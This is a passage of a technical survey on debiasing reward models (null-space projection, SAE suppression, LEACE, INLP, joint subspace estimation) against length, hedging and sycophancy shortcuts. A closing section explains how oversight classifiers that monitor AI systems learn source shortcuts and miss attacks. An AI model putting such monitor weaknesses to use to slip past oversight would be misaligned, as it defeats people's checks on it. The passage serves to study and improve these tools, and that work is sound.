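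The models' correlations with length went up, as they should when a penalty on length is removed. The correlation therefore can't measure success, since a developer who wanted it near zero would have judged the repair a failure on four of the five models.

After the edit, average accuracy on RewardBench 2 fell from 70.1% to 69.3%. The researchers conclude that the edit does not significantly degrade the models, but their test allowed a drop of up to 5 points, which is about the gap between the first and fifth models on the leaderboard. The Allen Institute's model lost 1.9 points.

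Best-of-N selection, where the reward model picks the highest-scoring of N responses, is closer to actual use. With 64 responses to each of 512 new prompts, the average size of the correlation between score and length within a prompt fell from 0.10 to 0.04. A competing method, which estimates the effect of length on the score and subtracts it, reduced the correlation across all prompts from 0.316 to 0.037 but left a correlation of 0.116 within prompts. ODIN has the same weakness. The correlation within prompts matters more because selection compares responses to a single prompt.

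For this test, the researchers fitted new directions using the longest and shortest responses to each of 293 other prompts. Those responses were not matched in content, so the directions may reflect differences other than length. In length-adjusted comparisons, the responses chosen by the edited models beat those chosen by the originals for four of the five models, but lost for the Allen Institute's model. On maths problems, the average accuracy of the selected answers rose from 62.1% to 62.8%, but essentially all of the gain came from DeBERTa.

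The projection worked well on hedging. It cut the accuracy lost when the correct answer hedges from an average of 22.6 points to between −3.6 and 1.8 points. Before the projection, Skywork-Llama-8B preferred the direct wording every time on maths questions. Afterwards, it did so 59.9% of the time when it could identify the correct answer and 50.8% of the time when it could not, a weak but sensible preference that the fixed penalty on hedging had hidden.

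Results for answer position varied by model. On maths questions, the standard deviation of DeBERTa's accuracy across positions A to D fell from 27.7 points to 4.3, but Skywork-Qwen-0.6B's fell only from 17.2 to 16.0.

The edit can also change the scale of the scores. In one Skywork model, removing the hedging direction shrank the average gap between good and bad responses from 20.2 points to 5.2, though accuracy barely changed. A developer who uses the edited model in reinforcement learning would have to retune any setting that depends on the size of the reward.

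### How strongly to project

Full strength is not always best. In another test, the researchers added "confidence: low", "medium" or "high" to each correct answer and recorded which version scored highest. In a well-calibrated reward model, high confidence should score best mainly on questions that the model gets right. They then removed the directions for the three confidence levels at different strengths and measured the rank correlation between preferred confidence and correctness:

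| Reward model | No edit | α = 0.5 | α = 1 | α = 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Qwen-8B | 0.182 | 0.328 | 0.386 | 0.008 |
| Skywork-Qwen-0.6B | 0.068 | 0.069 | 0.146 | 0.000 |
| AllenAI-Llama-8B | 0.271 | 0.332 | 0.102 | 0.055 |
| Skywork-Llama-8B | 0.350 | 0.353 | 0.129 | −0.005 |
| DeBERTa | 0.001 | 0.008 | 0.035 | 0.037 |

Projecting out the directions at full strength doubled the correlation for Skywork-Qwen-8B but cut it by almost two-thirds for Skywork-Llama-8B. The Llama-based models were already fairly well calibrated, so the directions probably carried useful information about confidence that the full projection removed.

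The collapse at α = 1.5 happens because the edited head's weight along p is (1 − α)(w·p), which at that value is half the original weight with the opposite sign. A reward model that rewarded high confidence would now penalize it. A developer should choose α for each model on held-out data and be suspicious of any best value above 1.

### Agreement with the user

Projection failed on sycophancy. The researchers took the direction that separates agreeing with a user's suggested answer from disagreeing, and removed it. They repeated the earlier test with wrong suggestions, and also measured how often each model followed a correct suggestion on questions it would otherwise get wrong:

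| Reward model and questions | Follows wrong suggestion, before | After | Follows correct suggestion, before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Qwen-8B, BIG-bench | 36.5% | 16.0% | 57.0% | 16.8% |
| AllenAI-Llama-8B, MMLU | 50.0% | 36.2% | 82.6% | 37.2% |
| AllenAI-Llama-8B, maths | 75.6% | 88.7% | 96.3% | 27.6% |

Harmful agreement usually fell, but helpful agreement fell much further. On maths, the Allen Institute's model got worse on both counts.

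This may be because agreement with a wrong suggestion looks nearly the same in the activations as agreement with a correct one. When the researchers trained linear classifiers to tell the two apart, the AUC was between 0.49 and 0.77, compared with 0.84 to 1.00 for verbose and concise answers. If so, no linear edit can remove one kind of agreement and keep the other. Telling them apart requires knowing whether the user is right, which the reward model gets wrong in these cases.

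*One Bias After Another* also classifies sensitivity to a particular model's writing style as too complex for a linear edit, but the evidence for this is weaker. One projection brought the AUC for style close to 0.53 in four of the five models, much as it did for hedging.

### Suppressing dictionary entries

A direction fitted to the average difference may mix the shortcut with other features. Sun, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *SteerRM*, tried to separate them with an SAE. Their method works as follows:

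1. GPT-4.1 mini writes 500 responses in Markdown and removes the formatting to make plain versions.
2. Existing SAEs, trained on the base language model, turn the activations of both versions into dictionary entries. Sun and colleagues use only the first ten layers, because the SAEs reconstruct the reward model's later layers badly.
3. Each entry gets a score that is high if the entry is much stronger in the Markdown version and if this difference varies little from pair to pair. The ten best entries are the targets.
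4. When the reward model scores a new response, the method sets these entries to zero and replaces the activation with the SAE's reconstruction.

Sun and colleagues tested it on six Llama-based reward models with RM-Bench. On average, accuracy rose by 7.3 points on the hard part and fell by 5.1 points on the easy part, where the shortcut helps. It fell by 1.0 point on the normal part, where both responses have the same style.

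They conclude that debiasing requires sparse decomposition, because a simpler edit without an SAE reduced average accuracy to between 47.6% and 59.5%. But that edit subtracted the whole average difference between Markdown and plain text from every activation, even when the response contained no Markdown, and repeated this at each target layer, instead of using a null-space projection. On the Skywork model, accuracy was 20.8% on the easy part and 81.5% on the hard part, so the edit had produced a strong preference for plain text. The experiment shows that a crude edit can overcorrect. A fairer comparison would have used a projection with a tuned strength.

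The entries also transfer poorly between reward models. When Sun and colleagues applied the ten entries found on Skywork to a reward model from the Tulu 3 project, hard accuracy rose from 33.9% to 62.3%, but easy accuracy fell from 91.9% to 54.2% and the overall average fell from 66.5% to 60.0%. Both models are built on Llama 3.1 and may encode Markdown similarly, but they evidently use that information differently.

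### Fixing neurons at their median

*Debiasing Reward Models via Causally Motivated Inference-Time Intervention* (Shinoda, Nishida and Nishida, 2026) edits individual neurons, so it doesn't need an SAE. The method, CIRM, correlates every neuron's activation with five features: length, paragraph breaks, exclamation marks, bold text and word overlap with the prompt. It then fixes the most strongly correlated neurons, fewer than 2% of the total, at their median values. Those neurons then have the same values for every response, so any remaining difference in scores must come from the rest of the network.

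Shinoda and colleagues compared CIRM with a simple penalty of 0.001 points per character. The table shows the change in RM-Bench accuracy, in points, with SteerRM's averages for its six other reward models:

| Edit and reward model | Easy | Normal | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIRM, FsfairX | +0.5 | 0.0 | −0.8 |
| CIRM, GRM | −0.5 | +0.4 | +1.9 |
| Length penalty, FsfairX | −6.0 | +1.4 | +9.7 |
| Length penalty, GRM | −2.7 | +0.1 | +5.6 |
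| SteerRM, average | −5.1 | −1.0 | +7.3 |

CIRM avoids a trade-off mainly because it changes little. The neurons it changes correlate with length, but that doesn't show the score depends on them, and many other neurons may carry the same information. The length penalty improved results on the hard part much more than CIRM did, and slightly improved them on the normal part too, without access to the network's internals. A more elaborate edit for length or formatting should have to outperform the penalty.

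To test CIRM in training, Shinoda and colleagues used each reward model to label preference pairs, trained language models on them with DPO, and compared their answers with GPT-4 Turbo's. With FsfairX, CIRM raised the Llama model's win rate from 49.7% to 51.2%, while the length penalty lowered it to 46.9%. After adjusting for length, however, the penalty had the higher win rate, 44.0% to CIRM's 39.5%.

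### Choosing which edits the head needs

Liu, Miao and colleagues (2026), in *BIASREDUCER*, edit only the head, but they prepare a separate edit for each of several attributes, such as length, confidence and sycophancy. For an attribute a, the new weights are

w′ = w − λ(w·C)C / (C·C)

C is the covariance between the activations and a learned measure of the attribute. If that measure were binary, C would point along the difference of means, and λ = 1 would give ordinary null-space projection.

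The measure comes from an SAE-style network with one entry reserved for each attribute. For example, training ties the length entry to actual differences in word count and to the effects of lengthening and shortening rewrites. BiasReducer then picks the λ that changes the scores most without lowering accuracy too much on ordinary held-out pairs. For a new dataset, it ranks the attributes by how strongly the reward varies with each one and by how much each edit would change the scores. It applies the top few edits, and this last step needs no preference labels.

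The table shows average accuracy for five reward models. Arena-StyleConflict is a set of human preferences that conflict with style, and the second column of figures comes from fine-tuning the same models with RRM's augmented data:

| Benchmark | Original | RRM fine-tuning | One edit | Several edits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RM-Bench, hard part | 52.5% | 56.8% | 58.7% | 60.8% |
| Arena-StyleConflict | 32.8% | 37.6% | 48.5% | 50.8% |
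| JudgeBiasBench | 67.0% | 71.6% | 73.0% | 73.9% |

The gains from several edits are 8.3, 18.0 and 6.9 points. They exceed the gains from retraining, even though the edits change only one vector. But the first two benchmarks consist of pairs in which style favors the wrong response, so an edit that made the reward model penalize good formatting would also score well on them. The limit on lost accuracy makes a large overcorrection of this kind less likely.

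The direction of the edit mattered most. When Liu and colleagues replaced C with the SAE's own dictionary direction for the attribute, a single edit gained only about half a point on each benchmark. A dictionary direction is used to reconstruct activations, and it doesn't necessarily match how activations move when the attribute changes.

They also used an edited 7-billion-parameter Mistral reward model in reinforcement learning. Before training, a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model averaged 274 words per response, and Claude Sonnet 5 rated its responses 4.24 out of 10. Training against the original reward model raised these figures to 331 words and 4.29, while training against the edited one raised them to 285 words and 4.53. For a small Llama model, the edit reduced length and sycophancy, and quality was the same with either reward model.

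### Letting a person choose what to remove

All these methods need data on the shortcut, such as labels, measurements or matched pairs. *Sparse Feature Circuits* (2024) introduced SHIFT, which replaces this data with a person's judgment. SHIFT finds the SAE entries that most affect a classifier's output, and a person reads the texts that activate each entry and decides whether it is relevant to the task. SHIFT then disables the irrelevant entries. The main test case is a classifier that infers people's professions from their biographies and uses gender as a shortcut. The person would keep an entry for medical vocabulary. *Mechanistic Interpretability for Neural Networks* (2026) gives detectors of feminine pronouns as an example of entries to remove.

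SHIFT can work even if gender and profession coincide in every training example, when there are no conflicting examples to rebalance with. In the original experiments, it was significantly more effective than disabling individual neurons, even though the neuron method had the advantage of using gender labels to choose which neurons to disable.

The dictionary has to contain entries that separate the shortcut from the task. *Decoding Dark Matter* (2024) reports a worst-group accuracy of 76.0% for SHIFT with a general-purpose SAE and 88.5% with one specialised for the subject. The paper used an automatic search on gender-balanced data to choose the entries, so the improvement does not show how well people choose them.

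*Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders on Targeted Concept Erasure Tasks* (2024) replaced the person with a language model, which filtered entries that an automatic method had already linked to the shortcut. Scores before and after this filter had a correlation of 0.81, so the filter made little difference to how the SAEs compared. The automatic method needs shortcut labels, however, and a developer who has them could use LEACE instead.

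For reward models, a person's judgment about which entries to disable would be harder to rely on. A pronoun has little to do with someone's profession, but lists or caveats may be relevant to some prompts and not others, and disabling an entry for them removes its effect on every prompt.

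## Why removal goes wrong in high-dimensional representations

In the two-coordinate example, we knew exactly which direction represented length. In a real reward model, a developer has to estimate that direction in a space with perhaps 4,096 coordinates. The developer may have only a few hundred texts to work with, and those texts usually differ in more than length.

### More dimensions than examples

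A linear probe in 4,096 dimensions can fit even random labels on 200 training texts, so a perfect fit is weak evidence that the probe has found a real pattern. Many different directions also fit equally well. The activations of the 200 texts span at most 200 dimensions, which leaves at least 3,896 dimensions orthogonal to all of them. Adding any vector from those dimensions to the probe's weights doesn't change its predictions on the training texts.

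The difference of means involves no such choice, but it is noisy. Suppose a feature moves activations by 3 units along one direction, and every coordinate also varies independently with variance 1. If the developer averages 100 texts with the feature and 100 without it, the error in each coordinate of the difference has variance 1/100 + 1/100 = 0.02. Across 4,096 coordinates, the squared length of the error is about 4,096 × 0.02 = 82. The estimated vector is therefore about √(9 + 82) = 9.5 units long. Its component along the true direction is only about 3 units, so its cosine with that direction is about 3/9.5, or 0.31.

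Projecting out this estimate removes the entire average gap on the 200 texts used to compute it. On new texts, for a head aligned with the true direction, 1 − 0.31² = 90% of the gap remains, where 0.31 is the cosine between the estimate and the true direction. Raising the cosine to 0.9 would take about 3,900 texts of each kind and still leave 19% of the gap.

Jin, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *Iterative Erasure Count Is Not an Affine-Invariant Concept Dimension*, simulated activations with 1,024 coordinates in which the first coordinate alone determined the label, so deleting it would erase the concept. When they projected out a difference-of-means direction fitted on 100 examples, a new classifier still detected the concept with an AUC of 0.881. With 8,000 examples, the AUC fell to 0.572. They also tested a version of LEACE on activations from a video model, where the concept was whether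 a hand was touching an object. The AUC was 0.876 after fitting on 100 examples and 0.647 after fitting on 6,000.

The edit, the checking classifier and the final test each need their own texts. If the classifier learns from the same texts as the edit, the group means are exactly equal there, so its loss is lowest when every coordinate has a weight of zero. It then outputs a constant and gets an AUC of exactly 0.5 on any test set, however badly the edit has failed.

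The error is usually smaller for real activations than in this example, because they vary mostly along a few directions and the error depends on the total variance, not on the number of coordinates. If the variances add up to 200 instead of 4,096, the squared length of the error is 4 and the cosine is 0.83. But the remaining error lies mostly along the directions in which texts vary most, such as topic or overall quality, so the estimate mixes the shortcut with features the developer wants to keep.

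Matched pairs reduce the noise, because subtracting the activations of one version from those of the other cancels the content they share. If the activations of the two versions have a correlation of 0.9 in every coordinate, the error for 100 pairs has a squared length of 8.2, and the cosine rises from 0.31 to 0.72 without any extra texts.

### How a probe absorbs the task

A probe can learn the wrong direction even with unlimited data. *Probing Classifiers Are Unreliable for Concept Removal and Detection* (Kumar, Tan and Sharma, 2022) proves this under conditions that favour the probe. The proof assumes that the activation splits cleanly into concept features, which change when the concept changes, and task features, which don't. It also assumes that a classifier can predict the concept with 100% accuracy from the concept features alone.

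Their lemma concerns a probe that maximises its margin, the distance from its boundary to the nearest example. (Logistic regression approaches the same boundary on separable data if trained long enough.) The best probe that uses only concept features has a few examples nearest to its boundary. If the task features can also separate the concept labels on those examples, a maximum-margin probe that can use both kinds of features will give the task features nonzero weight.

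Four examples are enough to show why. The first coordinate is the task feature, and the sign of the second is the concept label:

| Activation (task, concept) | Concept label | Distance from boundary, clean probe (0, 1) | Distance, tilted probe (0.6, 0.8) |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0.75, 1) | + | 1 | 1.25 |
| (−0.75, −1) | − | 1 | 1.25 |
| (−0.75, 3) | + | 3 | 1.95 |
| (0.75, −3) | − | 3 | 1.95 |

Both probes classify all four examples correctly. The tilted probe has the larger margin, 1.25 instead of 1, so training favors it. The task feature is uncorrelated with the concept in these examples, so balancing the data wouldn't prevent the tilt. But the difference of means is (0, 4), which points exactly along the concept.

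Now suppose a developer projects out the tilted probe to protect a classifier that reads only the task coordinate. Before the edit, this classifier outputs 1 for both (1, 1) and (1, −1), as it should. For the point (1, 1), the dot product with the probe is 1.4, and subtracting 1.4 × (0.6, 0.8) leaves (0.16, −0.12). For (1, −1), the dot product is −0.2, which leaves (1.12, −0.84). The classifier now outputs 0.16 for one point and 1.12 for the other. Its output has become

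0.64 × task − 0.48 × concept

so a classifier that ignored the concept now depends on it. If the concept is strong enough, the output even changes sign. The point (1, 2) gives −0.32.

Kumar and colleagues prove that once INLP's first projection has mixed the features, later projections cannot separate them. Each further projection in a new direction shrinks the activations, and enough projections can destroy all the information, which in two dimensions takes only a second projection.

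### INLP and adversarial training on clean classifiers

To test the theory on real networks, Kumar and colleagues applied INLP to classifiers that did not rely on the concept. They had trained each one on examples with a single value of the concept, so the concept could not help predict the label. A good removal method should leave such a classifier unchanged.

In one task, the classifier decided whether one sentence contradicts another, and the concept was the presence of negation words such as "never". The researchers varied how often the task label and the concept label agreed in the data given to INLP. At every level of agreement above 50%, INLP eventually reduced the classifier to guessing. On two Twitter tasks, where the concepts were the author's gender and race, accuracy fell below 60%.

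The usual precaution is to stop removal when accuracy on the main task drops. In a synthetic task where sentence length was the concept to remove and agreed with the main-task label in 80% of examples, accuracy dropped too late for this to work. By then, changing the length shifted the classifier's predicted probability by about 25 percentage points, more than it did before removal.

These results also count against amnesic probing, which treats a drop in performance after removing a concept as evidence that the model used it, because performance dropped here even though the models had not used the concept. Removing random directions as a control doesn't solve the problem, because they rarely contain as much task-relevant information as the directions removed for the concept.

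Adversarial training has a related weakness. If the task and concept labels agree 80% of the time, an adversary can predict the concept with 80% accuracy from task features alone, so that accuracy doesn't establish whether the representation still contains concept features. Kumar and colleagues prove that a representation that keeps some concept features can have a larger margin on the main task than one that keeps none, with the same adversary accuracy, so training may produce it.

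In one set of experiments, adversarial training reduced reliance on negation words, but substantial reliance remained. It did not significantly reduce reliance on the spurious concept in the other three tasks, and it made one clean classifier start using the concept.

### What LEACE promises when features are correlated

The difference of means pointed in the concept's direction in the four-example table because the task and the concept were uncorrelated there. If both coordinates are 1 or −1 and agree in 80% of texts, then texts with the concept average 0.6 on the task coordinate and texts without it average −0.6. The difference of means is then (1.2, 2), which has a large task component.

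LEACE, which equalises the group means with the smallest possible change, turns (task, concept) into (task − 0.6 × concept, 0). The clean classifier now outputs 0.4 for (1, 1) and 1.6 for (1, −1). Its output averages zero both with and without the concept, as LEACE guarantees, but this depends on the 80% agreement between the task and the concept. On texts where the two are unrelated, the output averages −0.6 with the concept and 0.6 without it, so a linear predictor can detect the concept again.

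For a reward model, the task coordinate could be correctness and the concept length. After this edit, a reward model that had correctly ignored length would penalise long answers by 1.2 points. Training a language model against the edited model would also change how often length and correctness agree, so the guarantee would no longer hold.

*Removing Spurious Concepts from Neural Network Representations via Joint Subspace Estimation* (Holstege, Wouters and colleagues, 2024) tested LEACE in a simulation with 20 coordinates. LEACE prevented prediction of the concept's label, but on test data where the task and the concept were uncorrelated, a regression could still recover some of the feature behind that label.

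Matched pairs avoid the problem if the edit leaves the task unchanged. The difference of means is then (0, 2), and projecting it out does not affect the task coordinate. Kumar and colleagues also point to counterfactual pairs as a more promising approach, but add that the quality of the results depends on how varied the pairs are and whether they cover every aspect of the concept. For example, pairs that lengthen answers only through repetition may miss the direction in which extra caveats move the activation.

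### Two features on nearly the same line

Perfect pairs and unlimited data still don't help if the network represents a shortcut and a useful feature in nearly the same direction. Samanta, Singh and Chaudhuri (2026), in *Hidden, Not Deleted*, derive the cost of separating them. Let u be the direction of the useful feature and v that of the shortcut, both of length one, with cosine ρ. Suppose a linear edit P leaves u unchanged and maps v to zero. Then P must stretch some direction by a factor of at least

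1 / √(1 − ρ²)

To prove this, we can write u = ρv + √(1 − ρ²)s, where s is a unit vector perpendicular to v. Since P removes v and keeps u, it must map √(1 − ρ²)s to u, which lengthens s by a factor of 1/√(1 − ρ²). Anything else that varies along s, including noise, grows by the same factor.

| Cosine between the features | Length of useful feature left by ordinary projection | Minimum stretch needed to keep all of it |
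|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 87% | 1.2 |
| 0.9 | 44% | 2.3 |
| 0.99 | 14% | 7.1 |
| 1 | 0% | impossible |

This doesn't contradict LEACE's guarantee, which covers only the erased feature. Samanta and colleagues placed two features, A and B, in exactly opposite directions in small autoencoders, networks that compress their inputs and reconstruct them. Applying LEACE to B lowered the AUC for detecting B from 0.853 to 0.502, but it also raised the squared error in reconstructing A from 0.020 to 0.044.

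Networks can also learn such shared lines on their own. When the autoencoders were free to learn their directions, A and B were nearly opposite in 5% of runs if they occurred independently and in 48% if they never occurred together. Preventing them from occurring together also made each feature somewhat rarer, which may account for part of the increase. Hedging and confidence rarely occur in the same sentence, so a reward model might well store them in nearly opposite directions.

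### Why agreement with the user resists projection

Shared directions may also explain why projection failed on sycophancy in *One Bias After Another*, where removing the agreement direction generally reduced helpful agreement more than harmful agreement. If the directions for the two kinds of agreement had a cosine of 0.99, removing one and keeping the other would require stretching some vectors at least sevenfold. The study does not report this cosine, so applying the bound here is speculative.

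The study does include a test with one round of INLP. The table gives the range of AUCs across the five reward models:

| Groups to separate | First classifier | After removing one direction |
|---|---|---|
| Verbose and concise answers | 0.84–1.00 | 0.51–0.77 |
| Hedged and direct answers | 0.81–1.00 | 0.52–0.56 |
| Positions of the chosen option | 0.64–0.94 | 0.51–0.54 |
| Agreement with a wrong and with a correct suggestion | 0.49–0.77 | 0.38–0.53 |

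For hedging and position, one projection removes almost everything a linear classifier could use. The researchers take the low AUCs for the two kinds of agreement as a sign that both kinds share a direction. But the activations may contain no usable information about whether the user is right, in which case no edit, linear or nonlinear, could help.

The researchers suggest that an AUC below 0.5 after the projection reflects several redundant encodings. A simpler explanation is that the second classifier fitted noise that happened to have the opposite correlation with the label in the test data.

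### The number of projections is not a dimension

In Skywork-Qwen-0.6B, one projection reduced the AUC for length only from 1.00 to 0.77. *One Bias After Another* interprets this as length being encoded along several directions. However, Jin and colleagues prove that the number of projections does not reliably indicate how many dimensions a concept occupies.

Let S and N be independent random numbers, and let the concept be the sign of S. Suppose a network stores them as (S + N, N). The best linear probe has weights (1, −1), which recover S exactly. Projecting out that direction leaves only the component along (1, 1), which is proportional to S + 2N. This still depends on S, so INLP needs a second projection, which removes everything that is left. If the network had stored the two numbers as (S, N), one projection would have removed S and kept N. Both versions contain the same information,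 since each can be computed from the other.

The discrepancy can be much larger. In a simulation with eight coordinates, removing a two-dimensional concept took two projections in the undistorted coordinates and eight in each of 200 distorted versions. The effect also appeared in the video model's activations, where new classifiers trained after ten projections detected hand contact with an average AUC of 0.665 in the original coordinates and 0.776 after an invertible remixing.

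The count stays the same under any such remixing if the procedure measures angles using the covariance of the activations, as LEACE does. Even then, errors in estimating the direction can leave some of the concept behind and make a single direction look like several. If a developer needs 35 rounds of INLP to remove length, that number therefore depends on INLP and the coordinates, and doesn't show that length occupies 35 dimensions.

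### What survives erasure

Information can remain in a representation even when linear probes can't detect it. In another experiment, Samanta and colleagues trained their autoencoders to reconstruct every input except feature B. B interfered with the other reconstructions, so training shrank its contribution to the compressed code from 0.2 to 0.0025. The AUC of a linear probe for B fell from 0.867 to 0.508, close to guessing, but a classifier built from decision trees still reached 0.718.

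This trace was so weak that adding noise with a tenth of the code's original magnitude reduced the tree classifier's score to 0.506. A linear head with ordinary weights would hardly respond to it, though further training could in principle amplify it. The autoencoders were tiny, with 16 inputs and a four-number code, so the experiment shows that such traces can remain but doesn't show how common they are in reward models.

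A weak output also doesn't show that the information has been removed. When the researchers instead trained the autoencoders to suppress the output for B while keeping the code fixed, the AUC of that output fell to 0.505. Restoring only the output's constant term raised the AUC back to 0.815. The information was still present, but below the threshold at which the output responds.

If the edit comes before the last layer, later layers can rebuild the concept with very little computation. Suppose that after erasure, long answers lie at 1 or −1 along some direction, equally often, and short answers lie at 0. Both groups average zero, but a later layer can compute ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x), where ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. The result is 1 for every long answer and 0 for every short one, so a linear head can separate them perfectly.

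If a developer erases length information only from the last token's activation, attention in later layers can also copy it back from the other tokens. Neither problem arises when the developer edits the activation just before a linear head.

### When dictionary entries split and overlap

Sparse autoencoders (SAEs) avoid fitting a direction to a labelled contrast, but they have similar problems. A larger dictionary often uses several entries for what a smaller one represents with a single entry, which researchers call feature splitting. Instead of one entry for lists, it may have separate entries for numbered steps in recipes, bullet points in essays and options in a comparison. If five such entries contribute equally to the reward, disabling the one for recipes removes only a fifth of the effect, but a test that used only recipes might suggest that the whole effect had gone.

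The dictionary's entries also overlap, because 16,384 directions can't all be at right angles in a 4,096-dimensional space. Suppose an entry for lists and an entry for step-by-step instructions have a cosine of 0.5, with strengths of 4 and 2 in some response. Setting the list entry to zero still leaves a component of 2 × 0.5 = 1 along the list direction, which comes from the instructions entry. Projecting out the list direction removes that component too, but it shortens the instructions entry's contribution by 13%.

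A developer can limit the damage from splitting by choosing entries as a group, measuring how much of the counterfactual effect disappears when they are all turned off, and repeating the measurement on several kinds of prompt. Overlap is harder to deal with because, as with any two features that share a direction, removing one also removes part of the other.

### Estimating the shortcut and the task together

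Holstege and colleagues developed joint subspace estimation (JSE) to address the absorption of task features. JSE fits two logistic regressions at the same time, one to predict the shortcut and one to predict the main-task label, and requires their weight vectors to be at right angles. A correlation between the shortcut and the label tends to tilt each weight vector towards the other's feature, but the constraint stops them from both tilting.

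JSE repeats this to find further directions. It treats a direction as part of the shortcut only if the direction predicts the shortcut better than chance and better than it predicts the task. INLP lacks the second test, and in the 20-coordinate simulation, one of its projections removed a direction that predicted the task better than it predicted the shortcut.

On the image benchmarks Waterbirds and CelebA, JSE had higher worst-group accuracy than INLP, LEACE and R-LACE, especially when the shortcut was strongly correlated with the label. On text, where the task was again to detect contradictions and the shortcut was "!!" added to some sentences, JSE only matched LEACE and R-LACE. Holstege and colleagues suspect that fine-tuning the language model had made the contradiction and "!!" features overlap. When they started from a model that hadn't been trained on the "!!" sentences, JSE was the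 only method that didn't reduce the model's accuracy.

The text result is more relevant to reward models, where JSE has a further difficulty because it needs labels for the main task, and preference labels already favour long answers. The task regression may therefore treat part of the length direction as part of the task, and JSE would then leave that part in place when it should remove it. Questions with known answers would provide safer labels.

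### Testing the method on a scorer that needs no repair

Kumar and colleagues also propose a spuriousness score, which measures how much a classifier depends on a shortcut without requiring anyone to locate the shortcut inside the network:

spuriousness = | 1 − (accuracy of the classifier) / (accuracy of a clean classifier) |

Both accuracies are for the examples where the shortcut and the label disagree. If a clean classifier gets 80% of those right and the edited one gets 60%, the score is 0.25. In the synthetic task, the researchers could change the shortcut directly and measure the effect on the prediction. The score had a correlation of 0.83 with that effect.

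Because the score is an absolute value, an edited classifier that gets 100% of those examples right also scores 0.25. This is useful because doing better than a clean classifier where the shortcut misleads is a sign of overcorrection. The score's weak point is the clean classifier, which the researchers train on examples that all have the same value of the shortcut. This leaves less training data and doesn't address other shortcuts.

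A developer can use the same idea to test a removal method before relying on it. For length, the developer would fit a head on pairs of equally long responses, confirm with counterfactual pairs that padding doesn't change its score, and then apply the edit. If padding changes the score afterwards, the edit has introduced a dependence on length and will probably do similar damage to the reward model the developer wants to repair.

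## Shortcuts in classifiers and probes that monitor AI systems

A reward model learns by comparing two responses to the same prompt, so whatever the two have in common can't predict which one is preferred. An oversight classifier scores texts one at a time, so anything that differs between its positive and negative examples is a possible cue, including topic, length, formatting and the system prompt.

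Harmful examples are scarce, because few users attack a chatbot and models seldom lie in ways that anyone can verify. Developers therefore take harmful examples from public attack datasets or have a language model write them, and take harmless ones from ordinary traffic. A text's source then predicts its label, so the classifier can learn to recognise the source instead of the harmful content.

When attacks are rare, reviewers can also spend most of their time on false alarms. Suppose 1 request in 10,000 is an attack, and a classifier catches 90% of attacks and flags 1% of ordinary requests. In a million requests, it catches 90 attacks and raises about 10,000 false alarms, so fewer than one flag in a hundred is correct. A shortcut that flags another 1% of ordinary requests nearly doubles the reviewers' work.

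### A header that separates the sources

Suppose a developer has 1,000 harmful prompts from one attack dataset and 1,000 harmless ones from a chat log. Every harmful prompt starts with the line "Task:" and no harmless one does. The classifier also has a rough measure of harmfulness that is right for 90% of prompts in each group. Both cues take the value +1 or −1.

In logistic regression that starts from zero, every example pushes the header's weight up, while a tenth of the examples push the content weight down. The header therefore has the larger weight throughout training. With no penalty on large weights, the content weight settles at ½ ln(0.9/0.1) ≈ 1.10 and the header's weight keeps growing. The header decides every case:

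| Test prompts | Result |
|---|---|
| New prompts from the same two sources | 100% correct |
| Harmful prompts from elsewhere, without the header | none flagged |
| Harmless prompts from elsewhere, with the header | all flagged |

A high AUC could hide the failure. If no test prompt has the header, only content affects the ranking, and a random harmful prompt outranks a random harmless one 90% of the time, counting ties as half. The AUC is therefore 0.90, but the classifier flags nothing at its usual threshold.

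Rebalancing can't help because no training prompt conflicts with the header, so the developer needs new examples. Adding 112 harmful prompts without the header and 112 harmless ones with it lowers the header's accuracy to just under 90%. If the content measure is still right 90% of the time and its errors are unrelated to the header, the classifier now relies on content whenever the two cues disagree. Deleting "Task:" from every prompt would be simpler, but real sources differ in many ways that nobody has listed.

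### Identity terms in toxicity classifiers

Developers ran into this problem years ago in classifiers for online comments. For *Measuring and Mitigating Unintended Bias in Text Classification* (2017), Dixon, Li and colleagues at Jigsaw, a unit of Google, trained a network on 127,820 comments from Wikipedia's discussion pages. The network gave high toxicity scores to harmless sentences such as "I am a gay man". The word "gay" appeared in 3% of toxic comments but only 0.5% of all comments. Since about 10% of all comments were toxic, more than half of the comments containing "gay" must have been toxic.

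Dixon and colleagues added 4,620 Wikipedia passages to the training data that used the most affected identity terms in harmless ways. They balanced the data separately at each text length because toxic comments tended to be shorter. To measure bias, they used template sentences to compare the false-alarm rate for each identity term with the overall rate, then added up the differences. The total fell by 29%, and AUC on ordinary comments barely changed.

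All the new passages came from one source and had the same label, so the network could have learned only that encyclopaedic prose is harmless. This is unlikely to be the whole explanation, because adding 4,620 random passages from Wikipedia articles as a control did not reduce the total measured bias. The targeted passages did reduce it, but about 70% remained.

Later work tried more automatic fixes. Zhou, Sap and colleagues (2021), in *Challenges in Automated Debiasing for Toxic Language Detection*, used 86,000 labelled tweets. One method trained the classifier together with a second model that saw only a list of suspect words, which gave the classifier less reason to rely on them. Another kept a third of the training tweets, chosen by how easily a model learned them. The last two columns show how often each classifier flagged harmless tweets that contained an inoffensive identity term or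 a swear word:

| Training | Accuracy | False alarms, identity terms | False alarms, swear words |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 94.2% | 10.2% | 64.7% |
| With a suspect-word model | 90.4% | 11.2% | 44.6% |
| Random third | 94.1% | 9.3% | 67.2% |
| Hardest third | 94.5% | 6.3% | 62.0% |
| Easiest third | 94.0% | 5.9% | 60.3% |

Training on the easiest third of the data produced the fewest false alarms on identity terms, even though those terms correlated more strongly with toxicity in that subset than in the full data. A correlation in the data was again a poor predictor of what the classifier used.

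Classifiers trained with these methods also flagged tweets in African American English too often. This was partly because some of the training labels were wrong, which rebalancing can't correct. Zhou and colleagues had GPT-3 translate tweets labelled toxic into the majority dialect, and relabelled a tweet as harmless if the classifier judged its translation harmless. This reduced the dialect bias more than debiasing a classifier trained on the original labels.

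This kind of mistake still happens. *Safety-Flag* (2026) gives the example of a writer who describes coming out to their parents as hard but freeing. Two small open language models, acting as moderators, flagged the sentence as harmful and a third did not, though one sentence can't establish an error rate.

### Leaving whole datasets out

Testing on a random sample of held-out prompts can't reveal a source shortcut, because the test prompts come from the same datasets as the training prompts. Leave-one-dataset-out (LODO) evaluation instead trains on every dataset except one, tests on the one left out, and repeats this for each dataset.

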